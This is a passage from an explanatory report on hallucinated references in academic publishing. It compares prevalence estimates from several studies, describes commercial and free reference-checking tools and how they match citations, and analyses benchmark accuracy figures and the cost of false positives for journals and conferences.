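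In their high-performance computing study, Bienz and colleagues also found a rate of 3.7% for 2025, with individual conferences ranging from under 2% to nearly 6%. But they counted some references in which the citing authors had reworded a real paper's title. These references are inaccurate but not strictly invalid, so the share of papers with an invalid reference is probably somewhat lower.

Computing education shows a similar rise from low numbers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers after conservative manual checks. At SIGCSE TS, a leading conference in the field, the number rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One paper at another conference had seven, so a few authors can change the totals noticeably.

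### Why the numbers differ

| Study | What it counts | Literature | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* and Grounded AI | Publications with an invalid reference | Five large publishers, all fields | 1.6% |
| Topaz's group | Papers with a fabricated reference that has a PubMed identifier | Open-access biomedicine | 0.22% |
| Zhao and colleagues | References, as a rise above the earlier baseline | Three preprint collections and PubMed Central | 0.21% to 1.91% of references |
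| Sakai and colleagues | Papers with a hallucinated reference to certain venues | Computational-linguistics conferences | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Papers with an untraceable reference or a reworded title | Four high-performance computing conferences | 3.7% |

*Nature*'s 110,000 is a number of publications, extrapolated to the whole literature, while Zhao and colleagues' 146,932 is a number of references in four collections. The affected papers in Topaz's audit averaged 1.4 fabricated references each. At that average, *Nature*'s 114,000 publications would contain about 164,000 invalid references, only slightly more than Zhao and colleagues estimate for just part of the literature. Either the *Nature* figure is too low, as its method suggests, or Zhao and colleagues' figure is too high.

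The two estimates are closer when compared by paper. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points across their four collections. *Nature*'s 1.6% is just below that range. The highest figures come from preprints, which anyone can post with little review, so a lower rate for large publishers is plausible.

The gap between *Nature* and *The Lancet* is much wider, with *Nature*'s estimated rate about seven times higher. The main reason is probably that the audit covered only references with PubMed identifiers, while *Nature*'s team could count any reference it could not find, including one with no identifier. *Nature*'s sample also covered fields such as computer science, where rates seem to be higher than in medicine.

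The difference between Topaz's group and Zhao and colleagues is harder to explain by field, because both studied PubMed Central. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's group found about one fabricated reference in every 7,700 it checked. Zhao and colleagues estimated one in 370 for August. Their figure for PubMed Central in that month, 8,140 references, is twice what Topaz's group found in more than three years. Topaz's group used only the open-access part of the archive, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. The groups' definitions matter much more. Topaz's group required an identifier that belonged to another work, a mismatch that survived several filters, and no trace in any of four databases. Zhao and colleagues needed only a rise in titles they couldn't match.

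Checking a few hundred of the unmatched PubMed Central references by hand would help settle which number is closer to the true rate. Until then, *The Lancet*'s 0.22% is best read as a minimum for biomedical papers, and Zhao and colleagues' rate as an estimate that depends on the baseline. For papers already in print, *Nature*'s 1.6% is the most relevant figure for a general publisher.

All these estimates for 2025 are somewhat out of date. Bienz and colleagues reported in February 2026 that they could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a complete reference, although it still added words to titles and gave wrong authors and DOIs. They expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve. The rate in Topaz's audit was still rising in early 2026, but most papers published then were submitted months earlier, and some authors will have used older models.

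## Other reference checkers and how they differ from Veracity

Veracity is one of many programs that check references. Companies sell some, publishers have built others for their own manuscripts, and academics give away the rest. Like Veracity, nearly all of them read the reference list, search for each cited work, then compare the reference with what they find. They differ mainly in where they search, how close a match has to be, and how much a person has to check afterwards.

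### GPTZero

GPTZero, a New York company known mostly for software that tries to detect AI-written text, launched a reference checker called Hallucination Check in January 2025. An AI agent searches the web and scholarly databases for each cited work and flags any reference it cannot find. The company recommends that a person then decide whether the reference is an AI-generated fake or an ordinary mistake. Some flagged references will be neither, since archival documents and unpublished works often cannot be found online.

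GPTZero has broadened its definition of a hallucinated reference. In December 2025, *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues) excluded any reference whose title and authors clearly matched a real work, even if everything else was wrong. A month later, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) also counted references with added or missing authors, or with a guessed first name in place of an initial. The newer rule is hard to apply consistently. Shmatko and colleagues give a reference with a missing author as an example of an ordinary flaw, and a person copying a long list of names can easily skip one.

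GPTZero says its reference checker catches 99 of 100 flawed references, but neither article describes a test behind that figure. The company also suggests using the checker and its AI-text detector to confirm each other's results. Hum, however, leaves AI-text detection out of Alchemist Review because it considers such detection unreliable.

### Screening the ICLR submissions

Esau and colleagues ran Hallucination Check on 300 of the roughly 20,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The tool flagged 90, and people confirmed that 50 of these had at least one hallucinated reference. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and most had missed the problem. Some of the 50 papers had an average rating of 8 out of 10.

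For at least a dozen of the 50 papers, the published example cites a real work but lists the wrong authors. One credits "Segment everything everywhere all at once", a real 2023 paper, to ten people who did not write it. Such references are badly wrong but not invalid, because the cited works exist. If those papers had no other bad references, at most 38 of the 300 (13%) cited a work that does not exist.

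GPTZero then worked with the conference on a much larger screening. Alex Cui, its chief technology officer, told Naddaf and Quill that the company had checked more than 700,000 references in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. The program chairs said that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. They rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference but would not say how many there were.

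ICLR's program chairs have described the procedure without naming GPTZero. The system extracted the references and checked them against several bibliographic databases and a web search. It had a "significant false positive rate", flagging, for example, references whose non-English titles the authors had translated. The area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, looked at the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people reviewed each flagged submission, and authors could appeal against a rejection. At two minutes per flag, a single pass through 9,000 flags would take 300 hours.

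The chairs' figures suggest that GPTZero's first sample was not typical, and GPTZero did not describe its 300 papers as a random sample. If one in six of the 19,525 submissions had a hallucinated reference, as in the sample, more than 3,200 papers would have been affected. But the chairs rejected only 779 without a full review, and that number covers every kind of violation. Other factors may explain part of the gap. Authors withdrew about 5,000 submissions, some perhaps before the screening, and the chairs may have been more lenient than GPTZero about wrong author lists.

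Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. GPTZero therefore stands to gain from alarming findings, much as Grounded AI does, although readers can check each example in its published lists.

### The NeurIPS findings

Shmatko and colleagues next scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. They report hundreds of hallucinated references and list 100 that a person confirmed. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. The higher number is 1.1% of the papers scanned, the percentage the NeurIPS board used in its reply, quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research*. The board had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but they evidently missed these.

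The 100 references are unevenly spread, and one paper about uncertainty in language models has at least 13 of them. In a few references, the authors are listed as "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname and Others", and one of these has a note that its web address is "to be updated". A person could have typed that as a placeholder and forgotten it. Another paper's authors replied that they had meant to cite a different, real work, and GPTZero published the correct reference.

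GPTZero's list is incomplete even for the papers on it. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) ran their own free checker on 50 of the papers and confirmed 36 hallucinated references GPTZero had not listed. By then, some authors had already corrected 26 of the references GPTZero had reported.

### Other services on sale

Grounded AI and GPTZero have the best-documented commercial checkers. *CiteAudit* (2026), a paper about an open checker, also mentions Citely, SwanRef and CiteCheck.ai. A publisher considering any of these should ask which databases it searches, whether it keeps uploaded manuscripts, and how many of its flags were wrong in a recent trial.

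Some journals already pay for software that can help check references, such as iThenticate, the plagiarism checker that Alison Johnston uses at her journal. But iThenticate does not look up each reference, and a genuine reference to a rarely cited work may have no match.

### Publishers' own tools

Frontiers, an open-access publisher, has built an AI tool that checks manuscripts at submission for hallucinated references and for references to irrelevant or retracted work. Veracity's checks are similar. Elena Vicario, Frontiers' head of research integrity, told Naddaf and Quill that about 5% of manuscripts show potential problems with references, and that some of the flags are wrong. Because the 5% combines three kinds of problem and includes false positives, the share of manuscripts with an invalid reference must be lower, perhaps much lower.

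Springer Nature has an in-house AI tool that looks for irrelevant references in submissions. Like Veracity's relevance check, it would probably pass an invented reference on the right subject. Chris Graf has said the publisher is also exploring ways to detect hallucinated references. It is unclear whether Springer Nature now has its own tool for this, though all five publishers in the *Nature* sample say they check references during screening and editing.

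The STM Association runs the STM Integrity Hub, a shared service that publishers can use to screen manuscripts for signs of paper mills and for submission to several journals at once. A publisher can't do the second check alone because it can't see its competitors' submissions. It is unclear whether the hub checks for invalid references. A shared record of confirmed invalid references could be useful, since an author rejected by one journal may send the same reference list to another.

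### CheckIfExist and its similarity scores

Most free tools come with a public account of how they decide, which neither Grounded AI nor GPTZero provides. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes one of the simplest, a web page where an author can paste a single reference or a whole list. She built it partly because many commercial services limit the number of free checks. The program handles each reference as follows:

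1. It removes formatting commands left over from LaTeX, a typesetting system common in the sciences.
2. It searches Crossref and takes up to three candidates. If there are none, it searches Semantic Scholar.
3. It scores how closely each candidate resembles the reference and keeps the best one.
4. If the best score is below 70 out of 100, or any field looks wrong, it also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists in all three databases.
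5. It adjusts the score, lists any problems and offers a corrected reference based on the database records. It reports that the work exists if the best score is above 50.

The title score depends on the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The program first puts both titles in lower case and removes everything except letters and numbers. It then calculates:

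similarity = 1 − (distance ÷ length of the longer title)

If an author types "Deep leaning" for "Deep learning", the distance is 1 and the longer title has 12 letters, so the similarity is 92%. The measure works well for typing errors but badly for missing subtitles. The title of Abbonato's paper, *CheckIfExist: Detecting Citation Hallucinations in the Era of AI-Generated Content*, has 71 letters. If a database listed it only as "CheckIfExist", the similarity would be about 17%.

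The author score is the percentage of the real authors whose surnames appear in the reference. When the title is more than 80% similar but the author score is below 90%, the program calculates:

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

The Gofflot reference has the right title but none of the right authors, so it would score 100 − 50 = 50. The program then deducts 20 points for the author mismatch and 10 to 20 for each apparently invented author. With three wrong names, the confidence falls to zero or below, although the paper on beige fat cells is real. Abbonato does not make clear whether the "exists" verdict uses the score before or after the 50-point deduction. If the verdict uses the score after it, the paper narrowly fails, because the score must be above 50. A user should therefore read the list of problems rather than rely on the verdict.

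For a well-matched reference in a structured format, the program averages the scores for title, authors, journal and year. It adds as many as 10 points if several databases agree on the authors.

The comparison of author lists could cause false alarms. In Abbonato's pseudocode, an author counts as confirmed only if all three databases list them, and everyone else is suspect. If OpenAlex had no record of a paper, the program would label all its authors as potentially fabricated. Her written description is more lenient, treating names as suspect only if they appear in one database or none. The difference matters most for poorly indexed journals.

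The program waits 0.8 seconds between references to stay within the databases' rate limits, so a list of 40 takes at least half a minute. It can export the corrected list in BibTeX, a file format for references.

### Checkers that keep the manuscript private

A reviewer who uploads a confidential manuscript to a website may break the journal's rules, and some conferences forbid reviewers to use generative AI. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) avoids both problems by running on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection or a generative model. It extracts the references from a PDF, labels the parts of each one with a small neural network, and looks for the title in downloaded databases.

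HalluCiteChecker compares only titles. They must be at least 90% similar, measured by the same kind of character count that CheckIfExist uses, so a 70-character title can differ by seven characters. Sakai and colleagues chose titles because reference lists usually print them in full but often shorten the names of authors and journals. This avoids many false positives, but the program accepts a real title with invented authors. Its default databases are arXiv, DBLP (computer science) and the ACL Anthology (computational linguistics), so it would flag almost every reference in a medical manuscript unless the user supplied a suitable database.

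Stringhini and Blackburn's Hallucinator is stricter, because both the title and the set of authors must match. It also checks that any DOI or arXiv number leads to the cited paper. The program searches eight scholarly databases and the web, and labels web results as weaker evidence. It sends reference details to these services, but the manuscript can stay on the user's computer. An AI coding assistant wrote nearly all the software, but the program does not use AI to judge references.

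Hallucinator's strict rule can flag genuine references. A database may list the editor of a book where the reference names the author of a chapter, or one may list a company's report under the company's name and the other under its staff. Hallucinator can't search Google Scholar automatically because Google blocks such programs, but it gives the user a Google Scholar link for each suspicious reference.

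Two conference program chairs created Hallucinator for their own work. They found hallucinated references in 8 of 408 submissions to ACSAC 2025, a computer-security conference, and in 11 of 298 submissions in one round for ICWSM 2026, a social media conference. They presumably used an earlier version for ACSAC, since the project's code dates from January 2026. One invented paper was so plausible that its supposed author, another conference chair, had to check their own publication list. In a speed test, the program processed 187 papers with 9,777 references in 22 minutes.

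### RefChecker and the leading conferences

RefChecker adds a language model for references that databases cannot settle. Russinovich explains in *RefChecker* that the program first searches Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology. It sends a reference for closer inspection if none of them has the work, if the DOI or web address leads elsewhere, or if the reference cites at least three authors and fewer than 60% of them match. A year that is off by one does not trigger this inspection.

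The language model then has to search the web for a page devoted to the cited work. A mention in another paper's reference list does not count, because invented references can spread from paper to paper. If the model finds such a page, RefChecker compares the reference with it field by field, so the model's judgment that a reference is real is not enough to clear it. The final verdict is that a hallucination is likely, unlikely or uncertain.

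The web search makes RefChecker more useful than HalluCiteChecker for reports and other works outside the databases, but it requires an account with a commercial AI provider. Language models can also introduce errors. Russinovich recommends using a model to read complicated reference lists but warns that GPT-4o may invent DOIs while doing so. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), the AtomGPT reference checker, which combines a language model with Semantic Scholar, gives results that vary from run to run because of how the model extracts references.

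RefChecker also reports ordinary errors, some of them trivial. In Russinovich's sample output, it marks a reference as wrong because the author is "Minh-Thang Luong" in the reference and "Thang Luong" in the database. An editor would need to separate such errors from the much shorter list of likely hallucinations.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used the program on the final versions of papers accepted by ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML (also a machine-learning conference) and USENIX Security. They counted references to nonexistent works and references with substantially wrong author lists, but ignored errors in the year or venue. The share of such references was usually below 1%, but about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two. Some papers had five or more. They also found likely hallucinated references in award-winning papers.

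Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely hallucinated references in about 5% of NeurIPS papers, while GPTZero confirmed at least one in 1.1%. Different definitions don't easily explain the gap, because both groups count references to real papers with badly wrong authors as hallucinated. GPTZero listed only 100 of the hundreds of references it says it found, so its 1.1% is best treated as a minimum. The RefChecker figure of 5% covers "likely" hallucinations and may include some false positives.

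One scan of a whole conference cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking all 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $210, far less than the cost of the time people would spend checking the flags.

### CITECHECK and CiteAnchor

A single "not found" verdict doesn't distinguish an invented paper from a real one cited with a wrong author. Two research systems try to separate these cases. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (*CiteCheck*, 2026) developed one of them, CITECHECK, at FirstPrinciples. It sorts references into three groups: exact, minor (a real work with some wrong details) and major (no matching work).

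CITECHECK looks for the closest real publication in arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and can search the web if these fail. A language model then compares the reference with the record found, so the check doesn't depend on the model's memory of which papers exist. The model gives a score from 0 to 10, and two cut-off scores sort the references into three groups. The researchers chose the cut-offs using development examples that were not in the final test. A journal could in principle choose stricter cut-offs without repeating the searches.

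CITECHECK uses a second language model to review references whose link leads to a real paper but whose title describes a different one, much like the Zhang reference with its misleading DOI. This model can overrule the first. Unlike CiteVerify, from FirstPrinciples, CITECHECK does not judge whether a source supports a claim.

*CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) goes further in adapting the check to the source. It first decides whether a reference describes a paper, a book or a web page, because each needs different databases and has different essential details. For instance, a reference to a web page may be sound without a named author. CiteAnchor also distinguishes details that contradict the reference from details that are missing from the database. If a database record has no page numbers, it cannot show that those in the reference are wrong.

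CiteAnchor separates checking whether a reference is wrong from identifying the work the author meant. It suggests a correction only if the evidence points to exactly one real work, and otherwise leaves the intended work unidentified. This is a sensible way to handle a chimeric reference such as the Schleider one.

To test the system, Tong and colleagues examined 423 hallucinated references from real papers. They could trace 252 of them (60%) to a single real work, and in 185 of those only the listed authors were wrong. Many references that researchers call hallucinated are therefore not invalid in the strict sense. An editor who rejected papers for containing such references would often be rejecting them for describing a real source incorrectly.

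Tong and colleagues also report that NeurIPS used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers, as ICLR had done.

### bibCheck and smaller tools

Guillaume Cabanac worked with the French national research organisation CNRS on bibCheck, which checks whether a reference matches an existing work and whether that work has been retracted. CNRS scientists can use it for free. The retraction check makes it more useful to an author than most free tools, but its databases and matching rules do not appear to be public.

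Authors who keep their references in BibTeX can use *harcx*, a small free program that searches Semantic Scholar, DBLP and Google Scholar. It also looks up books by title or ISBN in Open Library, which few of the other free checkers do. CiteAudit divides the checking among five AI agents. It processes ten references in about two seconds, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

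Simple tools can also help clean up the published literature. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist, uses Python programs to look for mismatched metadata in references from Crossref. He told Naddaf and Quill that he had found more than 500 papers citing DOIs that were dead or led to the wrong work, checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer.

### The main tools compared

In the table, "unknown" means there is no clear public information, and "none described" means the tool's public description does not mention such a check.

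| Tool | Input | Sources searched | Existence check | Retraction check | Claim-support check | Place in the workflow | Method public? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracity | Manuscripts | Unnamed databases and the web | Closest match, then several fields | Yes | Yes, according to Grounded AI | Mostly submission; writing planned | No | Unknown |
| GPTZero | Documents | Unnamed databases and the web | AI agent searches for the work | None described | None described | Writing, review, conference screening | In outline | Unknown |
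| Frontiers' tool | Manuscripts | Unknown | Yes, details unknown | Yes | Unknown; checks relevance | Submission | No | In-house |
| bibCheck | References | Unknown | Yes, details unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Free to CNRS scientists |
| CheckIfExist | Pasted references, BibTeX | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | Title, authors, journal, year | None described | No | Writing, review | Yes | Free |
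| HalluCiteChecker | PDF | Offline arXiv, DBLP, ACL Anthology | Title only | None described | No | Writing, review, conference screening | Yes | Free |
| Hallucinator | PDF, BibTeX | Eight databases and the web | Title, authors, DOI, arXiv number | None described | No, but planned | Conference screening | Yes | Free |
| RefChecker | PDF, LaTeX, BibTeX, text | Five databases and the web | Several fields, then a language model | None described | No | Writing, conference screening | Yes | Free, plus AI fees |
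| CITECHECK | Single references | Four databases, optional web search | Language model scores the match | None described | No | Checking AI-written reports | Yes | Unknown |
| CiteAnchor | Single references | Databases chosen by source type, and the web | Fields chosen by source type | None described | No | Research system | Yes | Free code, plus AI and search fees |

Veracity's advantages over the free tools are its range of checks and its connection to submission systems. A publisher that only wants to know whether cited works exist can use a free tool whose method it can inspect.

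### Which kind to choose

CheckIfExist is the easiest place to start for an author with a list of journal articles. An author who cites many books may do better with harcx. The free reference manager Zotero warns users about retracted papers, which neither of these tools does. The author still has to open each source and read the relevant part.

A small journal should first find out whether its submission system already includes a checker, as eWorkflow does. If not, and if someone on the staff is comfortable installing software, RefChecker is a good choice for most scientific fields. A journal that can't send unpublished text to an AI company could use Hallucinator instead. In history or law, where many references are to books, cases and archives, these tools will probably flag too many genuine references. Checking a few references by hand in each manuscript may be a better use of an editor's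 time.

Conferences need to check thousands of papers in a few days. Hallucinator suits computer science, and RefChecker can download and scan all the papers from some conferences with one command. A conference could also hire a company, as ICLR did, but it would still need people to review the flagged references before the deadline.

A large publisher usually needs results inside its submission system, checks for retractions and irrelevant references, and a supplier that will fix problems quickly. Veracity or an in-house tool like Frontiers' fits those needs better than a free program that one or two academics maintain. Before signing a contract, the publisher could run a free checker and the paid one on the same few hundred manuscripts and have staff check every reference on which the two tools disagree.

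## How accurate reference checkers are in tests

No public test appears to compare Veracity with other checkers, but researchers have tested several free tools, GPTZero and some general-purpose language models. The results differ greatly, mostly in how often a checker flags a sound reference.

### Five free tools on 104 references

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on the reference lists of three scholarly documents. They checked all 104 references by hand and found problems in 33. The tools were RefChecker, CheckIfExist, Hallucinator, HalluCiteChecker and HalRef. HalRef compares titles, authors and years across four databases.

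In the table, recall is the share of problem references that the tool flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Tool | Problem references flagged, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
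| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false positives but missed almost half of the problems, as expected of a program that compares only titles. HalRef did no better than chance. Flagging all 104 references without checking them would have given a precision of 32%.

These percentages are rough. One document supplied 26 of the 33 problem references, so its subject or formatting could have changed the ranking. Even if the references were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 85% to 99% for RefChecker's recall and 39% to 62% for the share of sound references it flags.

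It is also unclear what the test measured. The 33 problem references include real works with the wrong authors, venue or DOI, so the recall figures do not show how well the tools find invalid references in particular. Badalova and Mayr also do not define which outputs counted as a flag. If RefChecker's warnings about trivial errors counted, an editor could quickly dismiss many of its 36 false positives. The reference-level data are public, so someone could rerun RefChecker and count only the "likely" verdicts.

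### Larger tests by the tools' developers

*CiteAudit* describes a much larger test that includes GPTZero and several general-purpose models that have since been superseded. Its real-world set has 3,356 references from papers and preprints, of which the researchers labelled 467 fake. They counted a reference as fake if its title, author list, venue or identifier was substantially wrong, so many of the 467 cite real works. A second, artificial set combines 3,586 sound references with 2,500 that the researchers altered or had language models invent.

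The false-positive rate in the table is the share of sound references that the checker flagged.

| Checker | False-positive rate, artificial set | False-positive rate, real-world set | Recall, real-world set | Precision, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 4% | 5% | 95% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% | 75% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 75% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 78% | 21% |
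| GPTZero | 17% | 47% | 72% | 20% |

CiteAudit's developers argue that the artificial set is a good substitute for the real one. Their statistical evidence is that GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both. This comparison leaves out the sound references, where the results changed most. GPT-5.2 flagged none of them in the artificial set and nearly half in the real one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged a much larger share in the artificial set than in the real one. A low false-positive rate on artificial data is therefore weak evidence of how a checker will perform on real reference lists.

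GPTZero's 47% false-positive rate in the CiteAudit test is hard to reconcile with its use at ICLR 2026, where it flagged about 9,000 of more than 700,000 references. Even if every flag had been wrong, its false-positive rate there would have been about 1.3%. Machine-learning papers mostly cite well-indexed work, which is unlikely to explain the whole gap. GPTZero may have used a stricter threshold for the conference, or the CiteAudit test may have counted milder warnings.

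Tong and colleagues tested CiteAnchor, which gives a language model search evidence and a procedure for weighing it, on the same 3,356 references. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it caught 378 of the 467 faulty references (81%) and wrongly flagged 54 of the 2,889 sound ones (1.9%). The same model without search or the procedure caught only 120 faulty references and also wrongly flagged 54 sound ones.

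They also reran CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna, keeping its original prompts. Its recall fell from 95% to 77%, and with a smaller model that anyone can download, it fell to 48%. A published accuracy figure therefore applies only to the combination of software and model that was tested. If a supplier switched to a cheaper model, its checker could become much less accurate while looking the same to customers.

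Khajavi and colleagues tested CITECHECK on 982 physics references. They left 356 unchanged and used GPT-4o-mini to corrupt details in 300 and turn the other 326 into references to invented papers. In the final test, on 792 of these references, CITECHECK classified 88.9% correctly. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples, classified 83.2% correctly.

CITECHECK did worst on references that cite real papers but get details wrong. Its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 81.7 out of 100 on these, compared with 86.1 on sound references and 98.3 on references to invented papers. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because all the original works were available online and 85% of the references led to arXiv. Results would probably be worse at a history journal, whose authors cite archives and old books.

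In all three papers, the developers' own tool has the best overall score. This alone doesn't discredit the results, since few people publish a tool that scores below its rivals. But the CiteAudit rerun is the only case here in which another group repeated a developer's test. The score dropped, though the other group had a competing tool and chose the models.

### A test with no sound references

*Hallucination Detector* reports a test of the AtomGPT checker on the 100 hallucinated references that GPTZero had confirmed in NeurIPS papers. The checker labelled 66 of them "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and six "verified". Its recall was 94% if "partial" counts as a flag and 66% otherwise.

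This test can't measure false positives because it contains no sound references, as the paper acknowledges. A program that labelled every reference as hallucinated would score 100%. The lack of sound references matters most for the "partial" label, which a sound reference might easily receive because of a typing error or an incomplete database record.

The recall figure may also be too high, because the test includes only references that GPTZero's checker had already flagged, all 100 of which a person then confirmed. AtomGPT might do worse on the ones that GPTZero missed in the same papers.

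The six misses are partly a result of how the program combines its scores, each of which runs from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A total of 80 or more counts as "verified". If the program can't extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title score in place of the missing score. One hallucinated reference scored 100 for its title and 33.3 for its authors, and the program found no journal. The total was 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3, so the reference passed. With no points for the missing journal, it would have scored 68.3 and been labelled "partial". Another reference had a convincing title but no authors or journal that the program could read, and it scored 100.

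The weights also favour the title over the authors, but for this task they should do the opposite. The hallucinated references averaged 62 for title but only 8 for authors, so the author list was a much better clue.

### How 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any work. A reader asked how this figure fitted the paper's breakdown of errors, and İlter re-examined the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, came out in November and puts the rate of fabricated references at 0.14%.

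The first audit used software to extract the references from PDFs. When the software dropped the space after a DOI, it treated the next few words as part of the DOI, and the link did not work. Of 154 references that the audit classed as having broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI and 33 had a DOI that was cut short. The software also failed to find any references in 16 of the 50 papers.

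For the second audit, İlter used the LaTeX files that the authors had uploaded to arXiv. These gave 9,281 references from all 50 papers, compared with 5,514 from 34 papers in the first audit. A program looked up each DOI and arXiv number, compared the titles, and searched Crossref and OpenAlex for works it had not yet confirmed. It did not count a search that failed for technical reasons as evidence that a work was missing.

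The program confirmed 8,645 references. İlter then reviewed 326 others by hand, with help from Anthropic's Claude, and classed 13 as fabricated. Those 13 references are 0.14% of the 9,012 checkable references (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

The first audit classed 939 references as untraceable. The second confirmed that 652 of these were real works. Another 208 did not match any reference in the source files and were probably pieces of tables or captions. None of the 939 was among the 13 references that the second audit found to be fabricated, so the first audit had a precision and recall of zero when judged against the second. Nine of the 13 were in papers whose references the first audit had failed to read.

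Even with clean source files, the automatic search was poor at identifying fabricated references. Of the 49 references it classed as not found or as having another work's identifier, only five were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabricated references as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers.

Nine of the 13 were chimeric. One cites "ContrastiveMix" as a NAACL 2024 long paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix is a short paper from the same conference, by Do, Lee and Hwang, about searching for information across languages.

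İlter tried to catch such cases automatically by looking for references whose title resembled a real work's but whose authors were different. This step flagged 67 references, including only two of the nine chimeric ones. Five other chimeric references had titles so altered that the search did not find the real paper, which left no authors to compare. The program classified the remaining two as real works whose titles had changed.

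The 0.14% figure also has limits. No second person checked the verdicts, and the program accepted a reference if its title or identifier matched, without comparing authors. A real title with invented authors would usually have passed, so İlter's rate is not directly comparable with rates from groups that count such references as hallucinated.

### Where the mistakes come from

Errors from reading PDFs are the easiest to avoid. Many authors submit Word or LaTeX files, and a checker that reads these directly should make far fewer mistakes when splitting the reference list into separate entries.

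Gaps in databases are harder to deal with. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on references to machine-learning papers. Most of the faulty references were made by altering real ones. When GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were allowed up to five lookups per reference, both caught at least 97% of the faulty references but flagged 43% to 48% of the sound ones. Without lookups, Sonnet flagged only about 13% of the sound ones. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although many real papers are missing from at least one database.

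Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack the work or a record contradicts the reference. They also tested a two-stage system in which a rule-based program handled the clear cases and Sonnet checked only the uncertain ones. The system caught 99% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the sound ones. They had developed the rule-based program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit.

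References to new papers cause more false positives, at least when a model relies on memory. Without lookups, GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of the sound references in the main test, nearly all of which were to papers from 2021 to 2023. It flagged 76% of the sound references to papers from 2024 and 2025. Searching doesn't fully solve this, because databases take time to add new work.

A reference can also have a correct identifier but false details. Two of İlter's chimeric references had the right arXiv number for the paper they distorted. One of them cites the real paper Self-Refine with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A checker that looked up only the arXiv number would find a real paper on the right subject and accept the reference.

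A language model can misread the evidence even when it has the right record. Tong and colleagues give the example of a reference to ATOM3D, a real paper with 13 authors. The reference lists ten authors, seven of whom are not among the 13. CiteAudit and two simpler methods all accepted it, and the simpler two reported in their explanations that the author list matched. An editor should therefore check the record itself rather than rely on a model's explanation.

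### What these rates mean for a journal

The journal in the earlier example receives 40,000 references a year in 1,000 manuscripts. If 200 of those references (one in 200) are invalid, CiteAnchor would, at its measured rates, correctly flag 162 of them (200 × 378/467) and wrongly flag 744 of the 39,800 sound ones (39,800 × 54/2,889). The table gives the same calculation for other checkers, assuming each flag takes five minutes to check.

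| Checker | True flags | False flags | Precision | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 194 | 20,180 | 1% | 1,698 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 109 | 11,211 | 1% | 943 |
| CiteAudit, as first published | 190 | 2,053 | 8% | 187 |
| Two-stage system from HALLMARK | 198 | 1,473 | 12% | 139 |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 162 | 744 | 18% | 75 |

RefChecker's precision falls from 47% in the test to 1% here, although its error rates are the same. Nearly a third of the references in the test were faulty, compared with only one in 200 here, so there are far more sound references to flag by mistake for each faulty one. For half of its flags to be right, a checker with high recall could wrongly flag only about one sound reference in 200, and none of the checkers in the table comes close to that rate.

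The share of CiteAnchor's flags that are right rises quickly as invalid references become more common. If 2.2% of references were invalid, which is the estimated rate among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators reject, about half of the flags would be right.

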